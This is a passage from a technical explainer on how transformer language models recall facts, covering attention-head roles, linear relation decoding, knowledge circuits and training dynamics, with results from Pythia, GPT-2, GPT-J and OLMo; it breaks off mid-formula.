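Researchers at Google DeepMind tested the same kind of probe on a larger scale in December 2023. They gave Pythia-2.8B prompts about 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football, keeping only those for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%.

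They first looked for the components that affect the answer directly. For each component, they replaced its output at the final position with its output for an athlete in a different sport, but only in the sum that produces the logits, so later layers still received the original output. Few components made a noticeable difference. The six most influential heads attended mostly to the last token of the athlete's name or to an attention sink earlier in the prompt.

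One of them, L16H20, attends from the final position to the name and writes the sport into the prediction. It also attends from the name's last token to that same token, which adds information about the sport to the vector there. The next five heads in importance, including L21H9, get much of their effect from reading this addition. When L21H9 extracts "basketball" for Michael Jordan, it is partly reading what L16H20 wrote five layers earlier, so the two heads are not independent sources of the fact.

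The team then replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a probe made from L16H20's $W_{OV}$ and the unembedding columns for the three sports. The choice of athletes guaranteed 100% accuracy before the replacement, and the probe scored 98%. Guessing would give about 33%. The probe only has to rank the right sport above two others, which is easier than ranking it above the whole vocabulary. For example, in the lists from Chughtai and colleagues, L16H20 ranks "singles" and "ATP" above "tennis" for Federer.

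The same probe was right about 90% of the time on vectors from layer 6, and it improved little after layer 8. It also worked almost as well when the prompt contained only the athlete's name. The model therefore looks up the sport at the name, mainly in early MLP layers, before L16H20 reads it and without needing a question about sport. For this relation, L16H20 turns a direction that already represents a sport into a higher score for that sport's token, rather than storing which athlete plays what. $M$ alone doesn't show which of these the head does.

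### Why heads don't match single relations

L17H2 gives both "Italy" and "Rome" for the Colosseum, although these answer different questions. To see what each head writes more generally, Chughtai and colleagues ran 10,000 random CounterFact prompts, listed the tokens that received each head's largest contributions on at least one prompt, and named the categories by hand.

| Head | Categories | Some of its top tokens |
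|---|---|---|
| L17H2 | International relations, politics | France, European, London, translation |
| L21H9 | Hedonism, wealth, sport, violence | stock, wrestling, beer, tennis, gun |
| L22H15 | Communication, sports | television, games, football, broadcast |
| L26H8 | Places, culture, universities | Dutch, Brazilian, French, UCLA |

Part of the explanation is that related tokens tend to have similar columns in $U$. A head that writes the vector $o$ raises the logit of token $t$ by $o\,u_t$. If the columns for "Italy" and "Rome" have length one and a dot product of 0.5, a head that writes 4 units in the direction of "Italy" also adds 2 to the logit of "Rome". Cancelling this side effect would use up some of the head's limited rank, and would help little if other components favour countries whenever the prompt asks for one.

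This doesn't explain why beer and tennis share a head. The likely reason is that a model has far more kinds of facts to recall than heads, and two unrelated categories can share $W_{OV}$ without much interference if few subjects belong to both. Researchers call heads that handle unrelated categories polysemantic. Federer's vector presumably contains little about breweries, so L21H9 writes "tennis" and not "beer". Bohr's "ATP" is the kind of mistake that sharing can cause.

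The categories are also wider than relations because, when the subject comes before the relation, the relation can't influence what a head writes from the subject. A head that writes "basketball" and "NBA" for Michael Jordan helps with both "plays the sport of" and "plays in the league called the", so training creates no pressure to split it into two heads. L17H30 has an even looser category, players and things that people play. From the tokens of "Michael Jordan", it adds more to "games" and "players" than to "basketball".

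The labels in the table are provisional. Ranking tokens by a head's largest contribution favours its most extreme outputs, and the prompts determine which categories can appear. CounterFact's many questions about countries and languages may make a head look more political than it would on ordinary text. Chughtai and colleagues also expect polysemantic heads to write common attributes more strongly than rare ones.

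Some relations are probably closer than others to having dedicated heads. Popovič and Färber found that, in the Llama 3 and Qwen3 models they studied, the range of answers a relation allows predicts how concentrated its features are in individual heads.

### Reading a head without the vocabulary

All these readings go through $U$, so they can miss information that has no token of its own. *InversionView* (Huang, Panwar et al., 2024) avoids this by finding other texts that make a head write nearly the same vector. It trains a second language model to generate candidate texts from the vector, runs each through the original model, and keeps those that produce a similar head output. The head's output encodes whatever the remaining texts have in common. If they all mention Nokia but differ in everything else, the head has written "Nokia" and nothing about the relation.

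The analysis covered 25 heads in the upper half of GPT-2 XL that often contribute to the prediction on fact prompts. When active, six of these heads almost always wrote information about the relation, and five almost always wrote information about the subject. What the others wrote varied by prompt. For example, L35H19 wrote information connecting the subject with the Philippines on one prompt, but on another it wrote the relation "performs on".

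When a head extracted information about the subject, it was usually the subject's most prominent attribute, whether or not the prompt was about that attribute. On a prompt about who owns something, one head's output indicated only that the subject was related to audio. On a prompt about a player's sport, a head wrote "soccer", but its output was almost the same for a sentence about the language a player speaks. Different heads sometimes wrote different attributes. For Joseph Schumpeter, the Austrian economist, one head wrote his profession and another wrote his language or nationality.

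The GPT-2 XL results are more direct evidence on Geva and colleagues' claim than the attention patterns in Pythia-2.8B, because GPT-2 XL is one of the two models in which they described the relation as a query. If the relation determined which attribute these heads extract, their outputs should have matched the question more often. But Huang and colleagues studied only 25 of 1,200 heads, so others may depend on the relation. They also checked the generated texts manually for 200 prompts, and used a fairly loose similarity threshold because the second model often failed to produce enough close matches.

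Two heads can extract different information from the same subject, such as its name or a fact about what the name refers to. In one pair of examples, the first head wrote little more than the words "York" and "University", so its output barely distinguished York University in Canada from the University of York in England. The second head distinguished them by writing information linking York University to Canada. However, its output for "U of York" was close to its output for the Canadian university. GPT-2 XL makes the same mistake, ranking "Toronto" as the second most likely continuation of "U of York is located in".

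### Linear relation decoding

We can also ask whether any linear map leads from the subject's vector to the attribute, without starting from a particular head. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for one such map per relation. Let $F(x_s)$ be the last-layer vector at the final position, viewed as a function of the subject's vector $x_s$ at some middle layer, with the relation fixed. $F$ includes everything the model does between those two layers, so it is far from linear. But any smooth function is nearly linear close to a given point. Its slope there is the Jacobian $J$, a matrix of how much each output entry changes when each input entry changes slightly.

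They compute the Jacobian for eight example subjects and average:

$$W_r = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} J_i, \qquad b_r = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\left[F(x_i) - x_i J_i\right], \qquad F(x_s) \approx \beta\, x_s W_r + b_r$$

With $\beta = 1$, this is the average of eight tangent approximations. In practice, this average underestimates how much the output changes from one subject to another, probably because of LayerNorm. A single larger $\beta$ per model, such as 2.25 in GPT-J, corrects for this.

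The map is faithful for a new subject if it gives the same top token as the full model. Faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of the 47 relations tested in GPT-J, which included facts, common-sense knowledge and grammar. It was much lower when the map started from the subject's raw embedding, so the early layers' processing is necessary. Projecting the subject's vector directly with $U$ also gave lower faithfulness, which means the attribute is present but in a form that the vocabulary projection doesn't show well.

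The model also seems to use the information that the map reads. An edit meant to make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar takes the difference between the output vectors for a guitarist and for Davis, runs it backwards through $W_r$, and adds the result to Davis's vector. For almost all relations, such edits produced the intended answer more often than the map had predicted the original one. The map can also recover facts that the model doesn't state. When a prompt claimed twice that England's capital is Oslo, or made similar false claims, GPT-J gave the true answer only 2% of the time. The map, applied to the subject's vector in those prompts, ranked the true answer first 54% of the time.

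Linear methods failed most clearly at extracting the name of a company's CEO. GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies, but no linear method matched its predictions more than 6% of the time at any layer. The methods generally did badly on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that these relations have too many possible answers for the model to encode them linearly at one layer.

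Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found the same spread in OLMo-3-7B, from 87.5% for a country's capital to 7.5% for a person's father. They could predict much of it without using the relation. They computed Jacobians on the neutral prompt "[subject] is known for", applied them to each subject's vector, and checked how highly the model's answer to the real question ranked. Across 28 relations, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. In GPT-J, the correlation was only 0.43. Whether a linear map works therefore seems to depend partly on how readily the model produces the attribute from the subject alone, and an athlete's sport is one of the most favorable cases.

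Geva and colleagues' attributes rate did not predict faithfulness in any of seven models, with correlations between −0.55 and 0.00. A vector can project to many words related to the subject without making the requested attribute easy to read.

High faithfulness can also mislead. Both studies score only the first token of the answer, and OLMo answers "University" for 54 of 91 people when asked where they studied. A map that always produces "University" would score fairly high on faithfulness without using any information about the person. For relations with very few possible answers, such as the gender of a name, a map can score well even if the subject's vector makes the answer only slightly more likely.

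### How this differs from a head's own map

The linear map for a relation summarises everything between the subject and the output, whereas $W_{OV}$ belongs to one head. If we kept the attention weights fixed and counted only what the heads add directly to the final vector, the Jacobian would be

$$J = \sum_h A^{(h)}\, W_{OV}^{(h)}$$

where $A^{(h)}$ is the attention weight of head $h$ on the subject (again leaving out LayerNorm). In this simplified case, the relation's map is a weighted sum of the heads' maps, and the relation can affect it only through the weights. The real Jacobian has further terms for changes in attention and for every route through other tokens or MLP layers. A faithful linear map is therefore compatible with heads that extract the attribute, but also with heads that pass on the subject's identity to MLPs that happen to behave almost linearly.

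Rohweder and colleagues tested how much of the map depends on the relation by combining the constant part $b_r$ of one relation with the subject part $x_s W_r$ of another. They used 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The map for capitals gave 12 correct capitals, and it still gave 12 when they replaced its subject part with the one from the map for largest cities. The constant part alone gave none. When they instead put the subject part for capitals into the map for largest cities, the number of correct largest cities fell from 12 to 8. For 24 athletes, exchanging the subject parts of "sport" and "position" changed the number of correct answers by at most two.

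The subject part therefore contributes much the same information about a subject under both relations, and the constant part largely determines which kind of answer ranks highest. This pattern would arise if subject heads wrote the same attributes regardless of the question and something else promoted the right kind of answer. But the paired relations are closely related, and the result might not hold for a pair such as "sport" and "country".

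### Do heads pass on the answer or the subject?

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, describe a different role for the heads. They compare recall to a function call in which attention heads move the argument, "France", to the final position and a later MLP layer applies the function "get capital" to it. They studied models from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2 7B, but most of the detailed analysis covers GPT-2 Small and 225 prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is".

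When the residual stream at the final position was projected, the country became prominent at layer 9 and the capital overtook it at layer 10, after the MLP and not after the attention heads. Two heads, L9H8 and L10H0, attended mostly to the country. The more they attended to it, the more strongly their outputs pointed towards the country's own token, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.90.

The output of the layer-10 MLP promotes neither "France" nor "Paris" when projected by itself. To find out what it does, Lv and colleagues approximated the output $m$ of each MLP layer as a weighted sum of the vectors that came before it, plus a constant vector:

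$$m \approx b + w_r\, x + \sum_h w_h\, a_h$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream entering the layer and $a_h$ is the output of head $h$ in the same layer. In the plane containing the output directions for the country and its capital, the constant $b$ in layer 10 points almost exactly from the country's direction to the capital's, with a cosine similarity of 0.946. The corresponding similarity is 0.661 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.821 in GPT-2 Large, and it is 0.635 for products and their developers in GPT-2 Small. These figures ignore the parts of $b$ outside the plane, so they describe a direction and not the size of the effect.

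This is good evidence that the MLP helps to turn a country into a capital, but not that it looks up which capital. The vector $b$ is the same for every country. It can raise all capitals and lower all countries, but it can't favour Paris for France and Rome for Italy. With invented numbers for a prompt about France:

| | France | Paris | Italy | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the MLP | 6 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
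| Added by $b$ | −1 | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| After the MLP | 5 | 7 | 1 | 4 |

The MLP moves "Paris" above "France", but "Paris" already ranked above "Rome" before the MLP. The rest of the approximation only rescales existing vectors, and it fits well. Replacing the MLP outputs with their approximations barely changed the average logit of the capital, which was 13.08 in one version of the model and 13.15 in the other. This suggests that the link between France and Paris comes from an earlier step.

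L9H8 itself is one candidate. When Lv and colleagues applied its $W_{OV}$ to the vector at the country's token, correct capitals appeared among the top five tokens, and some appeared even when they used raw embeddings. They call this a partial application of the function. L9H8, the most important head in the rival account, therefore both passes on the country and extracts its capital.

Word order also matters. In "the capital of France is", the relation comes first, so the vector at "France" may already contain it. With "France's capital is", the same two heads remained important, but the probability of the country at layer 9 fell from around 50% to 5%, so the stage at which the model seems to hold "France" as an argument is much less visible.

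### Measurements that separate the two accounts

Attention patterns are no better than knockout at distinguishing transport from extraction. It is more useful to compare how strongly the subject's name and the attribute appear in a head's own output. By this test, the heads in Pythia-2.8B mostly extract, since they write "tennis" rather than "Federer", while L10H0 in GPT-2 Small mostly transports.

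A name's absence from a head's vocabulary projection is weak evidence that the head doesn't transport it, because a head that writes for a later layer may use directions that $U$ doesn't show. Huang and colleagues checked this on six heads in GPT-2 Small that affect the answer through other heads. Even for the best of these heads, the name it was passing on was the most affected name in its projection on only 7.5% of prompts. For the fact prompts in GPT-2 XL, the projection often agreed with their own method, so the projection is more trustworthy there.

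Changing a head's output only along its direct path to the logits gives stronger evidence. If the head only passes the subject's identity to later MLPs, this change should have little effect, because those MLPs still receive the original output. In Google DeepMind's tests on Pythia-2.8B, changing the sport heads this way had a clear effect, so these heads must be writing the attribute itself.

The opposite test replaces the MLP outputs with those from a prompt about a different subject. If the MLPs turn the subject into the attribute, the answer should shift towards the other subject's attribute. Chughtai and colleagues replaced all MLP outputs at the final position on prompts about sports, and on average the answer did not shift. It did shift for some other relations, which they leave unexplained. They also summed the direct contributions of all MLP layers to the next-token prediction after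 "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of". The top tokens were "Niger" and "Burk" (the start of Burkina Faso), and "France" was not in the top 50. These MLPs promote countries in general, much as the constant $b$ promotes capitals.

A model could also do something in between. Ravfogel and colleagues describe a theoretical transformer whose first attention layer copies all of a subject's attributes to the relation token, and whose later layers use the relation to select one. The first layer would pass a test for extraction because it moves attributes rather than a name, even though it doesn't select among them. Heads that write a subject's main attributes regardless of the question fit this description better than they fit either of the original accounts.

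The balance between extraction and transport may well depend on the relation. The best evidence for extraction comes from sports and countries, which have few possible values. The best evidence for transport, from Yan and Jia, is strongest for songs and films, where almost every answer is different. Linear decoding fails for other relations with mostly different answers, such as CEOs and fathers, which is a reason to expect transport there. With fixed attention weights, a head's output is a linear function of the vector it reads. If no linear map recovers a company's CEO from its vector, heads that read that vector can't extract the CEO directly, and a non-linear step has to follow.

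Maps estimated from eight examples failed, but a working map may still exist. The direct-path test on prompts about CEOs would be a better check, because if the transport account is right, the heads that attend to the company should have almost no direct effect on the name.

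## How subject, relation and mixed heads add up to an answer

If a head writes a subject's main attributes whatever the prompt asks for, something else has to favour the right kind of answer. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model has to rank "basketball" above "Chicago" and "USA", which are also true of Jordan. Chughtai and colleagues argue that other components do this by adding to the same logits. They split every head's contribution by source token to see which part of the prompt each addition comes from.

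### Splitting one head's contribution

A head's direct logit contribution has one term per source token. Grouping these terms by the part of the prompt they belong to gives:

$$C(t) = \sum_{j \le N} A_{Nj}\, x_j W_{OV}\, u_t = C_{\text{prefix}}(t) + C_{\text{subj}}(t) + C_{\text{rel}}(t)$$

The prefix is the "Fact:" in front of every prompt.

Head L22H15 in Pythia-2.8B deals with sports and broadcasting. On "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it contributes these amounts:

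| Token | From the subject | From the relation | Whole head |
|---|---|---|---|
| basketball | 0.397 | 1.026 | 1.427 |
| games | about 0.27 | 1.082 | 1.354 |
| sports | 0.344 | 0.990 | 1.340 |

The figure of 0.27 is the total minus the relation's share. "Basketball" ranks first in the head's output from the subject tokens, followed by "football" at 0.354. "Games" ranks first in its output from the relation tokens, followed by "basketball". In the total, "basketball" leads "games" by 0.073.

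On its own, this lead raises the odds of "basketball" over "games" by only about 8%, so a confident answer requires many such contributions.

The split identifies the position a head reads from, which may differ from where the information originated. This matters most for the last token, "of", which counts as part of the relation. If an earlier head has copied something about Jordan to "of" and a later head reads it there, the later head's contribution counts as a relation contribution.

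### The ten-to-one rule

The prompts come from a hand-written set of 106, covering ten relations. Chughtai and colleagues kept a prompt if the right answer was among the model's top ten tokens, and the right answer usually ranked first. They avoided prompts with two right answers, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and attributes that can be inferred from a name alone, such as the gender of "Michael".

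For each relation, they average a head's two contributions to the correct attribute $a$ over all prompts and take the ratio:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{mean } C_{\text{subj}}(a)}{\text{mean } C_{\text{rel}}(a)}$$

A head is a subject head for a given relation if the ratio of the subject's share to the relation's is above 10, a relation head if the ratio is below 0.1, and a mixed head otherwise. L22H15 is clearly mixed, with a ratio of about 0.4 on the Jordan prompt, 0.9 for the baseball player Mike Trout and 1.6 for Tom Brady.

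Chughtai and colleagues call the cut-off somewhat arbitrary. One example is L26H8, a head that writes words related to places and is classified as mixed. For the Colosseum, it adds 0.963 to "Italy" from the subject and 0.109 from the relation, a ratio of 8.8. For the Eiffel Tower, it adds 1.815 and 0.086 to "France", a ratio of 21. For the Taj Mahal, it weakly promotes "Paris", and "India" ranks below 22,000th. With a cut-off of 5, or a few more French landmarks among the prompts, L26H8 might have been classified as a subject head.

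The ratio doesn't reflect the size of a head's contributions, so it is not very informative about heads that barely affect the answer. Taken literally, it also classes a head as mixed if one of its two contributions is negative, even if the other is far larger. The definition doesn't use attention weights, though in practice subject heads attend mostly to the subject and relation heads to the relation.

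*How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge* (2025) later applies the same scheme to models that continue pre-training on new facts, and calls the three types mover, relation and mixture heads. The scheme had to be reimplemented because the original code was not public.

### Relation heads promote a whole category

A relation head promotes many possible answers to a question, whatever the subject is. For Jordan's sport, the most important relation head ranks "games" and "roles" highest, with "soccer" at rank 5 (counting from 0), "tennis" at 8, "football" at 13, "violin" at 27 and "basketball" at 30. The head seems to promote things that people play. On "England has the capital city of", the top relation head promotes "city" (rank 0), "London" (7) and "Paris" (24).

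These heads favour some answers over others, but their preferences hardly change with the subject. One of them, L13H31, is important for both sports and countries. It appears to specialise in places, and Chughtai and colleagues suggest that sports fit this pattern because a word like "basketball" can begin the name of a place, as in "basketball stadium".

A relation head whose direct contribution stays steady could still pass information about the subject to later layers. To check this, they used patching, which copies a component's output from one prompt into a run on another. If the relation heads carried information about the athlete, inserting their outputs from a prompt about Roger Federer should move the answer for Jordan towards tennis.

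They patched the top five relation heads at once. For sports, the answer did not shift on average. For countries, the probability of the right answer did not fall on average, but its lead over the other subject's country shrank slightly. Patching also tended to help on prompts where the model's confidence had been low, which they tentatively attribute to a feature that represents confidence.

MLP layers at the final position do much the same job for a wider category. On the Jordan prompt, their summed contribution promotes "squash", "skiing", "rugby" and "cricket". On the prompt about England's capital, it promotes "Budapest", "Oslo" and "Birmingham". The MLPs boost the correct answer less than many alternatives. Chughtai and colleagues do not know whether these MLPs read the relation directly or respond to the relation heads' output.

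In some other models, MLPs do more than promote the category. Yan and Jia blocked attention from the last token to the subject and recorded how the MLP outputs changed. When the last token could attend to the subject, later MLPs promoted the answers more and the subject's own name less, so their contribution depended on the subject.

### What makes recall additive

For any prompt, Chughtai and colleagues define two sets of attributes. The set $S$ contains everything true of the subject, which for Kobe Bryant includes "NBA", "Lakers" and "USA". The set $R$ contains every possible answer to the question, such as "tennis", "golf" and "football". "Basketball" belongs to both:

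| | basketball | NBA | tennis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised by components that promote $S$ | yes | yes | no |
| Raised by components that promote $R$ | yes | no | yes |

They call this overlap constructive interference, after the way waves reinforce each other where they meet. They count recall as additive if it meets three conditions. Several components must independently raise the correct answer's logit relative to the vocabulary average. These components must differ in which other tokens they raise. Their contributions must reinforce each other on the correct answer, even if no single component ranks it first. The second condition excludes two identical heads that only make the model more confident.

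Their toy example is a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. It could memorise the answers, or it could add 1 for numbers divisible by 2, add 1 for numbers divisible by 3, and subtract 1.5 from every score. The number 6 then scores 0.5, 4 scores −0.5 and 5 scores −1.5, so only multiples of 6 score above zero. The answer depends on both tests, but the model can run each one without the other's result.

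Chughtai and colleagues speculate that models learn such sums because several shallow circuits are easier to build than one deep one. They do not test this explanation.

The first condition's claim of independence is doubtful for some heads. For example, L21H9 partly reads what L16H20 wrote at the athlete's name. Independence is more plausible for subject and relation heads, which mostly read from different tokens.

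The additive view also explains how a study can overlook relation heads. Researchers often measure a circuit by the difference between two logits, such as "Mary" minus "John" in prompts where the answer is one of two names. Any component that raises all names equally cancels out. Chughtai and colleagues point out that the best-known study of such prompts therefore explains how the model picks the right name but not why it predicts a name at all. Comparing "basketball" with "tennis" would hide relation heads in the same way. So would swapping head outputs between two athletes, as the Google DeepMind team did.

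### Subject information in the relation tokens

The two sources are less separate than the table above suggests, because L22H15's relation contribution changes with the athlete. Among the tokens the head promotes from the relation, "basketball" ranks second for Jordan, "baseball" ranks second for Trout, and "football" ranks first for Brady. The words "plays the sport of" are identical in all three prompts, so earlier layers must have moved information about the athlete to those words.

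Chughtai and colleagues tested this with attention knockout. They stopped every relation token except the last from attending to the subject, then checked the correct answer's rank in the relation contribution of six mixed heads. They used three prompts per head, for a total of 18 cases.

The answer fell in rank in 11 of the 18 cases, kept its rank in four and rose in three. For L22H15, "football" fell from rank 0 to 9 for Brady, but "basketball" rose from 1 to 0 for Jordan. For L21H23, "Italy" fell from 0 to 77 on the Colosseum prompt. The average fall was 167 places, but nearly all of that comes from L26H8 on the Taj Mahal prompt, where "India" already ranked below 22,000th. Without that case, the average is 9 places, and the median across all 18 is 2.

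Some information therefore travels through the earlier relation words, but this test suggests the effect is modest for most of these heads. The test may underestimate the effect, because the last token could still attend to the subject. If a mixed head attends from "of" back to "of", it can read whatever earlier heads moved to that position.

The effect was much clearer in a larger model, Pythia-6.9B, where L26H6 is the most important relation head for many sports prompts. It attends only to the relation tokens, so the ten-to-one rule classifies it as a relation head, but its output still depends on the subject. It promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham.

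The proposed explanation is that an earlier head attends from "sport" to the name and copies facts about the athlete, including the sport, to the position of "sport". L26H6 would then read both the general category and the athlete's particular sport from that position. Blocking all attention from the relation tokens to the subject made L26H6 go back to promoting the same set of sports for every player.

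A label such as "relation head" therefore describes where a head reads, which in a larger model may reveal little about whether the head's output depends on the subject. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that the mechanisms they found may not carry over to all model sizes, and they expect larger models to use more sophisticated circuits.

### Addition or selective extraction

Geva and colleagues describe heads that use the relation to select the requested attribute from the subject representation. In the additive account, the heads write several of the subject's attributes, and the requested one gets the highest logit because other components also raise it. The two accounts lead to different predictions about the wrong answers.

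Under selective extraction, the subject's other attributes should get little help. A prompt about the Colosseum's country should not make "ruins" more likely. Under addition, "ruins" should rise because it is true of the subject, and "Egypt" should rise because it is a country. These are some of the ranks that Chughtai and colleagues found, with the model's top token at 0:

| Question | Answer | Other possible answers | Other attributes of the subject |
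|---|---|---|---|
| Colosseum, country | Italy (0) | Albania (1), Egypt (13), Greece (15) | Rome (2), ancient (33), ruins (97) |
| Pasta, main macronutrient | carbohydrates (0) | protein (3), fiber (4), fat (12) | macaroni (49), fettuccine (54), spaghetti (217) |
| Alan Turing, university | Manchester (0) | Cambridge (1), Edinburgh (2) | computer science (13), Bletchley Park (29), England (38) |

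Both kinds of wrong answer rank high in a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, as expected if the heads' outputs add up to the answer. But the high rank of the other possible answers is weak evidence for this, because any model that gives Turing's university slightly less than full probability should rank other universities next, however it recalls facts.

The subject's other attributes are more informative, but they lack a baseline, such as where "ruins" ranks when the prompt is about a modern building. The columns are also hard to compare. For the Sydney Opera House, the list of possible answers has more than 50 countries, while the list of subject attributes has 14 entries, so the best three countries would tend to rank higher by chance alone.

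A selective mechanism can also make these mistakes if it lacks capacity. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on their one-layer models, whose MLP selects an attribute from the subject's embedding, by making the embeddings too small for 16 relations. In 78% to 84% of the errors, the model gave a true attribute of the right subject that answered a different question, compared with 0.37% expected by chance. At 48 dimensions, the model split the probability almost evenly between the right answer and the subject's other attributes. Finding "Bletchley Park" near the top is therefore compatible with imperfect selection.

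Evidence from inside the model distinguishes the accounts better. Several subject heads keep attending to the subject and writing the same attributes when the relation changes (the misfiring described earlier). This is hard to reconcile with the idea that those heads extract attributes selectively.

Popovič and Färber tested this differently, by training simple classifiers to identify which of five relations a prompt asked about from the outputs of attention heads, with five examples of each relation. Using each head's full output, the classifiers were right about 90% of the time in all four models. Using only the part that each head read from the subject's last token, they were right about 65% of the time. If heads extracted just the requested attribute, the accuracy using only that part should have been closer to 90%, because an attribute usually identifies the relation.

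Still, 65% is well above the 20% expected from guessing. Part of the difference could come from the type of subject, since a film and a person rarely appear in the same relations. The prompts also showed the model the whole sentence with blanks before asking it to fill them in, so the vector at the subject could already contain the relation. That isn't possible in "Beats Music is owned by", where the relation comes after the subject.

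Under either account, the heads work in one direction, from subject to attribute. Chughtai and colleagues think this partly explains the reversal curse, the finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". Training on "A is B" strengthens a route that reads A and writes B but not one that reads B, and Pythia uses different vectors for reading a token and for predicting it.

### Knowledge circuits

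Direct logit contributions measure only what each head adds directly to the prediction. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, also looked for the connections between components. They treated the model as a graph, set one connection at a time to zero, and permanently removed it if the log-probability of the answer fell by less than a small threshold. The remaining graph is the circuit for that kind of fact.

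Yao and colleagues' main example is "The official language of France is" in GPT-2 Medium. L14H13 attends to the relation and writes "language". L14H7 attends to "France", and its output already contains "French". Both heads feed the MLP in layer 17, after which "French" is the top token. They call L14H7 a mover head, but it acts as a subject head because it extracts the answer from the subject.

Removing each type of head from the circuit had the effect we would expect if their contributions add. Without the mover head, "Italian", "English" and "Spanish" became more likely, so the model still produced languages but was less tied to France. Without the relation head, words such as "a" and "that" became more likely. In this single prompt, the relation head supplied the category (languages) and the mover head supplied the specific member.

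One head in the same circuit may gate another. Most of L14H7's input comes from L7H14, an earlier relation head whose output includes languages such as "Arabic". Yao and colleagues suggest that L7H14 activates L14H7, though they have not confirmed this. If they are right, the relation affects the answer both by adding to the logits and by controlling a subject head.

Running these circuits with the rest of the model's connections switched off tests whether they are sufficient. The circuits keep less than 10% of the connections. On the facts used to find them, the circuits ranked the right answer among their top ten tokens 73% of the time on average, compared with 98% for the full model. On other facts of the same kinds, the circuits scored 47% and the full model 44%. Random circuits of the same size scored zero.

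Results vary more between individual types of fact. For the languages of countries, the score on other facts rose from 16% with the full model to 75% with the circuit, but for capitals both scored zero. Yao and colleagues suspect that the deleted components were adding noise. This is plausible if the answer is a sum, since deleting terms that favour other tokens can make the correct one more likely to win. However, setting most connections to zero puts the model in a state it never reaches in normal use.

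Editing experiments provide causal evidence about what mover heads read. The ROME method changes one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer about a subject. Before one such edit, head L15H3 attended to "controller" and wrote "controller". After the edit put "Intel" into the subject's representation, the head wrote "Intel". The edit did not change the head itself, so the head's output depends on what earlier layers supply at the subject.

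Errors can arise at the same step. When the model was asked for Malaysia's currency, both "Ringgit" and "Malaysian" were available before layer 15, and the mover head L15H10 extracted "Malaysian". Later layers strengthened the right answer, but not enough to make it the model's output.

### How head roles change during training

Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, followed attention heads through the training of OLMo-7B, which has 1,024 heads. They traced which components contributed noticeably to each predicted token in 40 training snapshots and the finished model.

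Their roles depend on when a head is active, not on which tokens it reads. A general head contributes to predictions throughout a sentence, while an entity head contributes to the tokens of the subject and the answer. A relation-answer head contributes when the model answers one type of question, and a fact-answer head contributes only for a particular fact. Under this scheme, a subject head and a relation head for the same question could both be relation-answer heads, so the counts can't be converted into the three types above.

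The number of active heads rose from 113 at the first snapshot to 423 in the finished model. General heads went from 94 to 233, relation-answer heads from 8 to 78, and fact-answer heads from 11 to 99. Hakimi and colleagues conclude that the model first develops broadly useful heads and specialises later.

The specialised heads were also the least stable. A general head had a 95% chance of still being general at the next snapshot, while a fact-answer head had a 48% chance of keeping its role and a 29% chance of becoming inactive. The MLP layers changed much less, though Hakimi and colleagues caution that a whole layer is more likely than a single head to look general.

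Some of this turnover may be an artifact of the fixed threshold that defines a fact-answer role. The threshold applies to one head on one fact, so a small change in the head's contribution can add or remove the role. The reported overlap between the fact-answer heads in the last snapshot and those in the finished model is also only 0.2, where 1 would mean identical sets. But the last snapshot comes after 838 billion tokens and the finished model after 2,731 billion, so most of training was still left for the heads to change.

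The model recalled facts well while its heads were still changing roles. Accuracy first reached 80% at the fifth snapshot for questions about places and at the fourteenth for questions about people's names. If the answer is a sum of many contributions, a model can replace some of them without losing the fact, but Hakimi and colleagues did not test whether this happened.

### Constructions that provably recall facts

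Two papers from 2026 prove that small transformers with hand-chosen weights can recall every fact in an idealised dataset. One construction adds contributions and the other selects an attribute.

Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, use a relation head that adds 1 to every attribute of the requested type. Their subject head works by suppression, subtracting 1 from every attribute that the subject does not have. In the construction by Nichani and colleagues, the subject head instead adds 1 to the attributes that the subject does have. For a question about Jordan's sport, the two designs give these scores:

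| | basketball | tennis | USA | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation head | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Subject head that suppresses | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Subject head that promotes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The second sum is 1 higher than the first for every attribute. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so both designs give the same odds between any two attributes. Suppression may play a part in larger models too. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) replaces the MLPs with a more interpretable substitute and traces the steps of a computation through it. On the Jordan prompt, it finds that the features for basketball inhibit football.

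The proof rests on strong assumptions. The model has one layer and no MLP. Every token has its own dimension, so no two tokens interfere. Each subject is a single token, and each question names the relation with one token, placed among random filler. The attention scores are so large that each head effectively attends to one token.

When Vasudeva and colleagues trained a three-head model of this kind, one head matched the subject head in the proof and another matched the relation head. Training from a different random starting point could instead produce the design that promotes. With 2,048 subjects instead of 256, the heads matched the construction poorly, but the model still recalled the facts perfectly. The construction is therefore one of several solutions, even in the setting it was made for.

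They also studied prompts that never state the relation, such as "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," where the model has to infer that the question is about countries. The same construction works for these prompts if the relation head reads the earlier answers instead of a relation word. The subject head has to attend to the latest subject, but its output-value matrix, which holds the facts, stays the same. After fine-tuning on half of the subjects, their trained models generalized to the rest.

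Ravfogel and colleagues prove that selection works as well. In their construction, the subject's embedding holds each attribute in a separate block of numbers, and a small MLP passes on only the block that the relation token names. For $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, an embedding of

$$d = 6R\log N + 1$$

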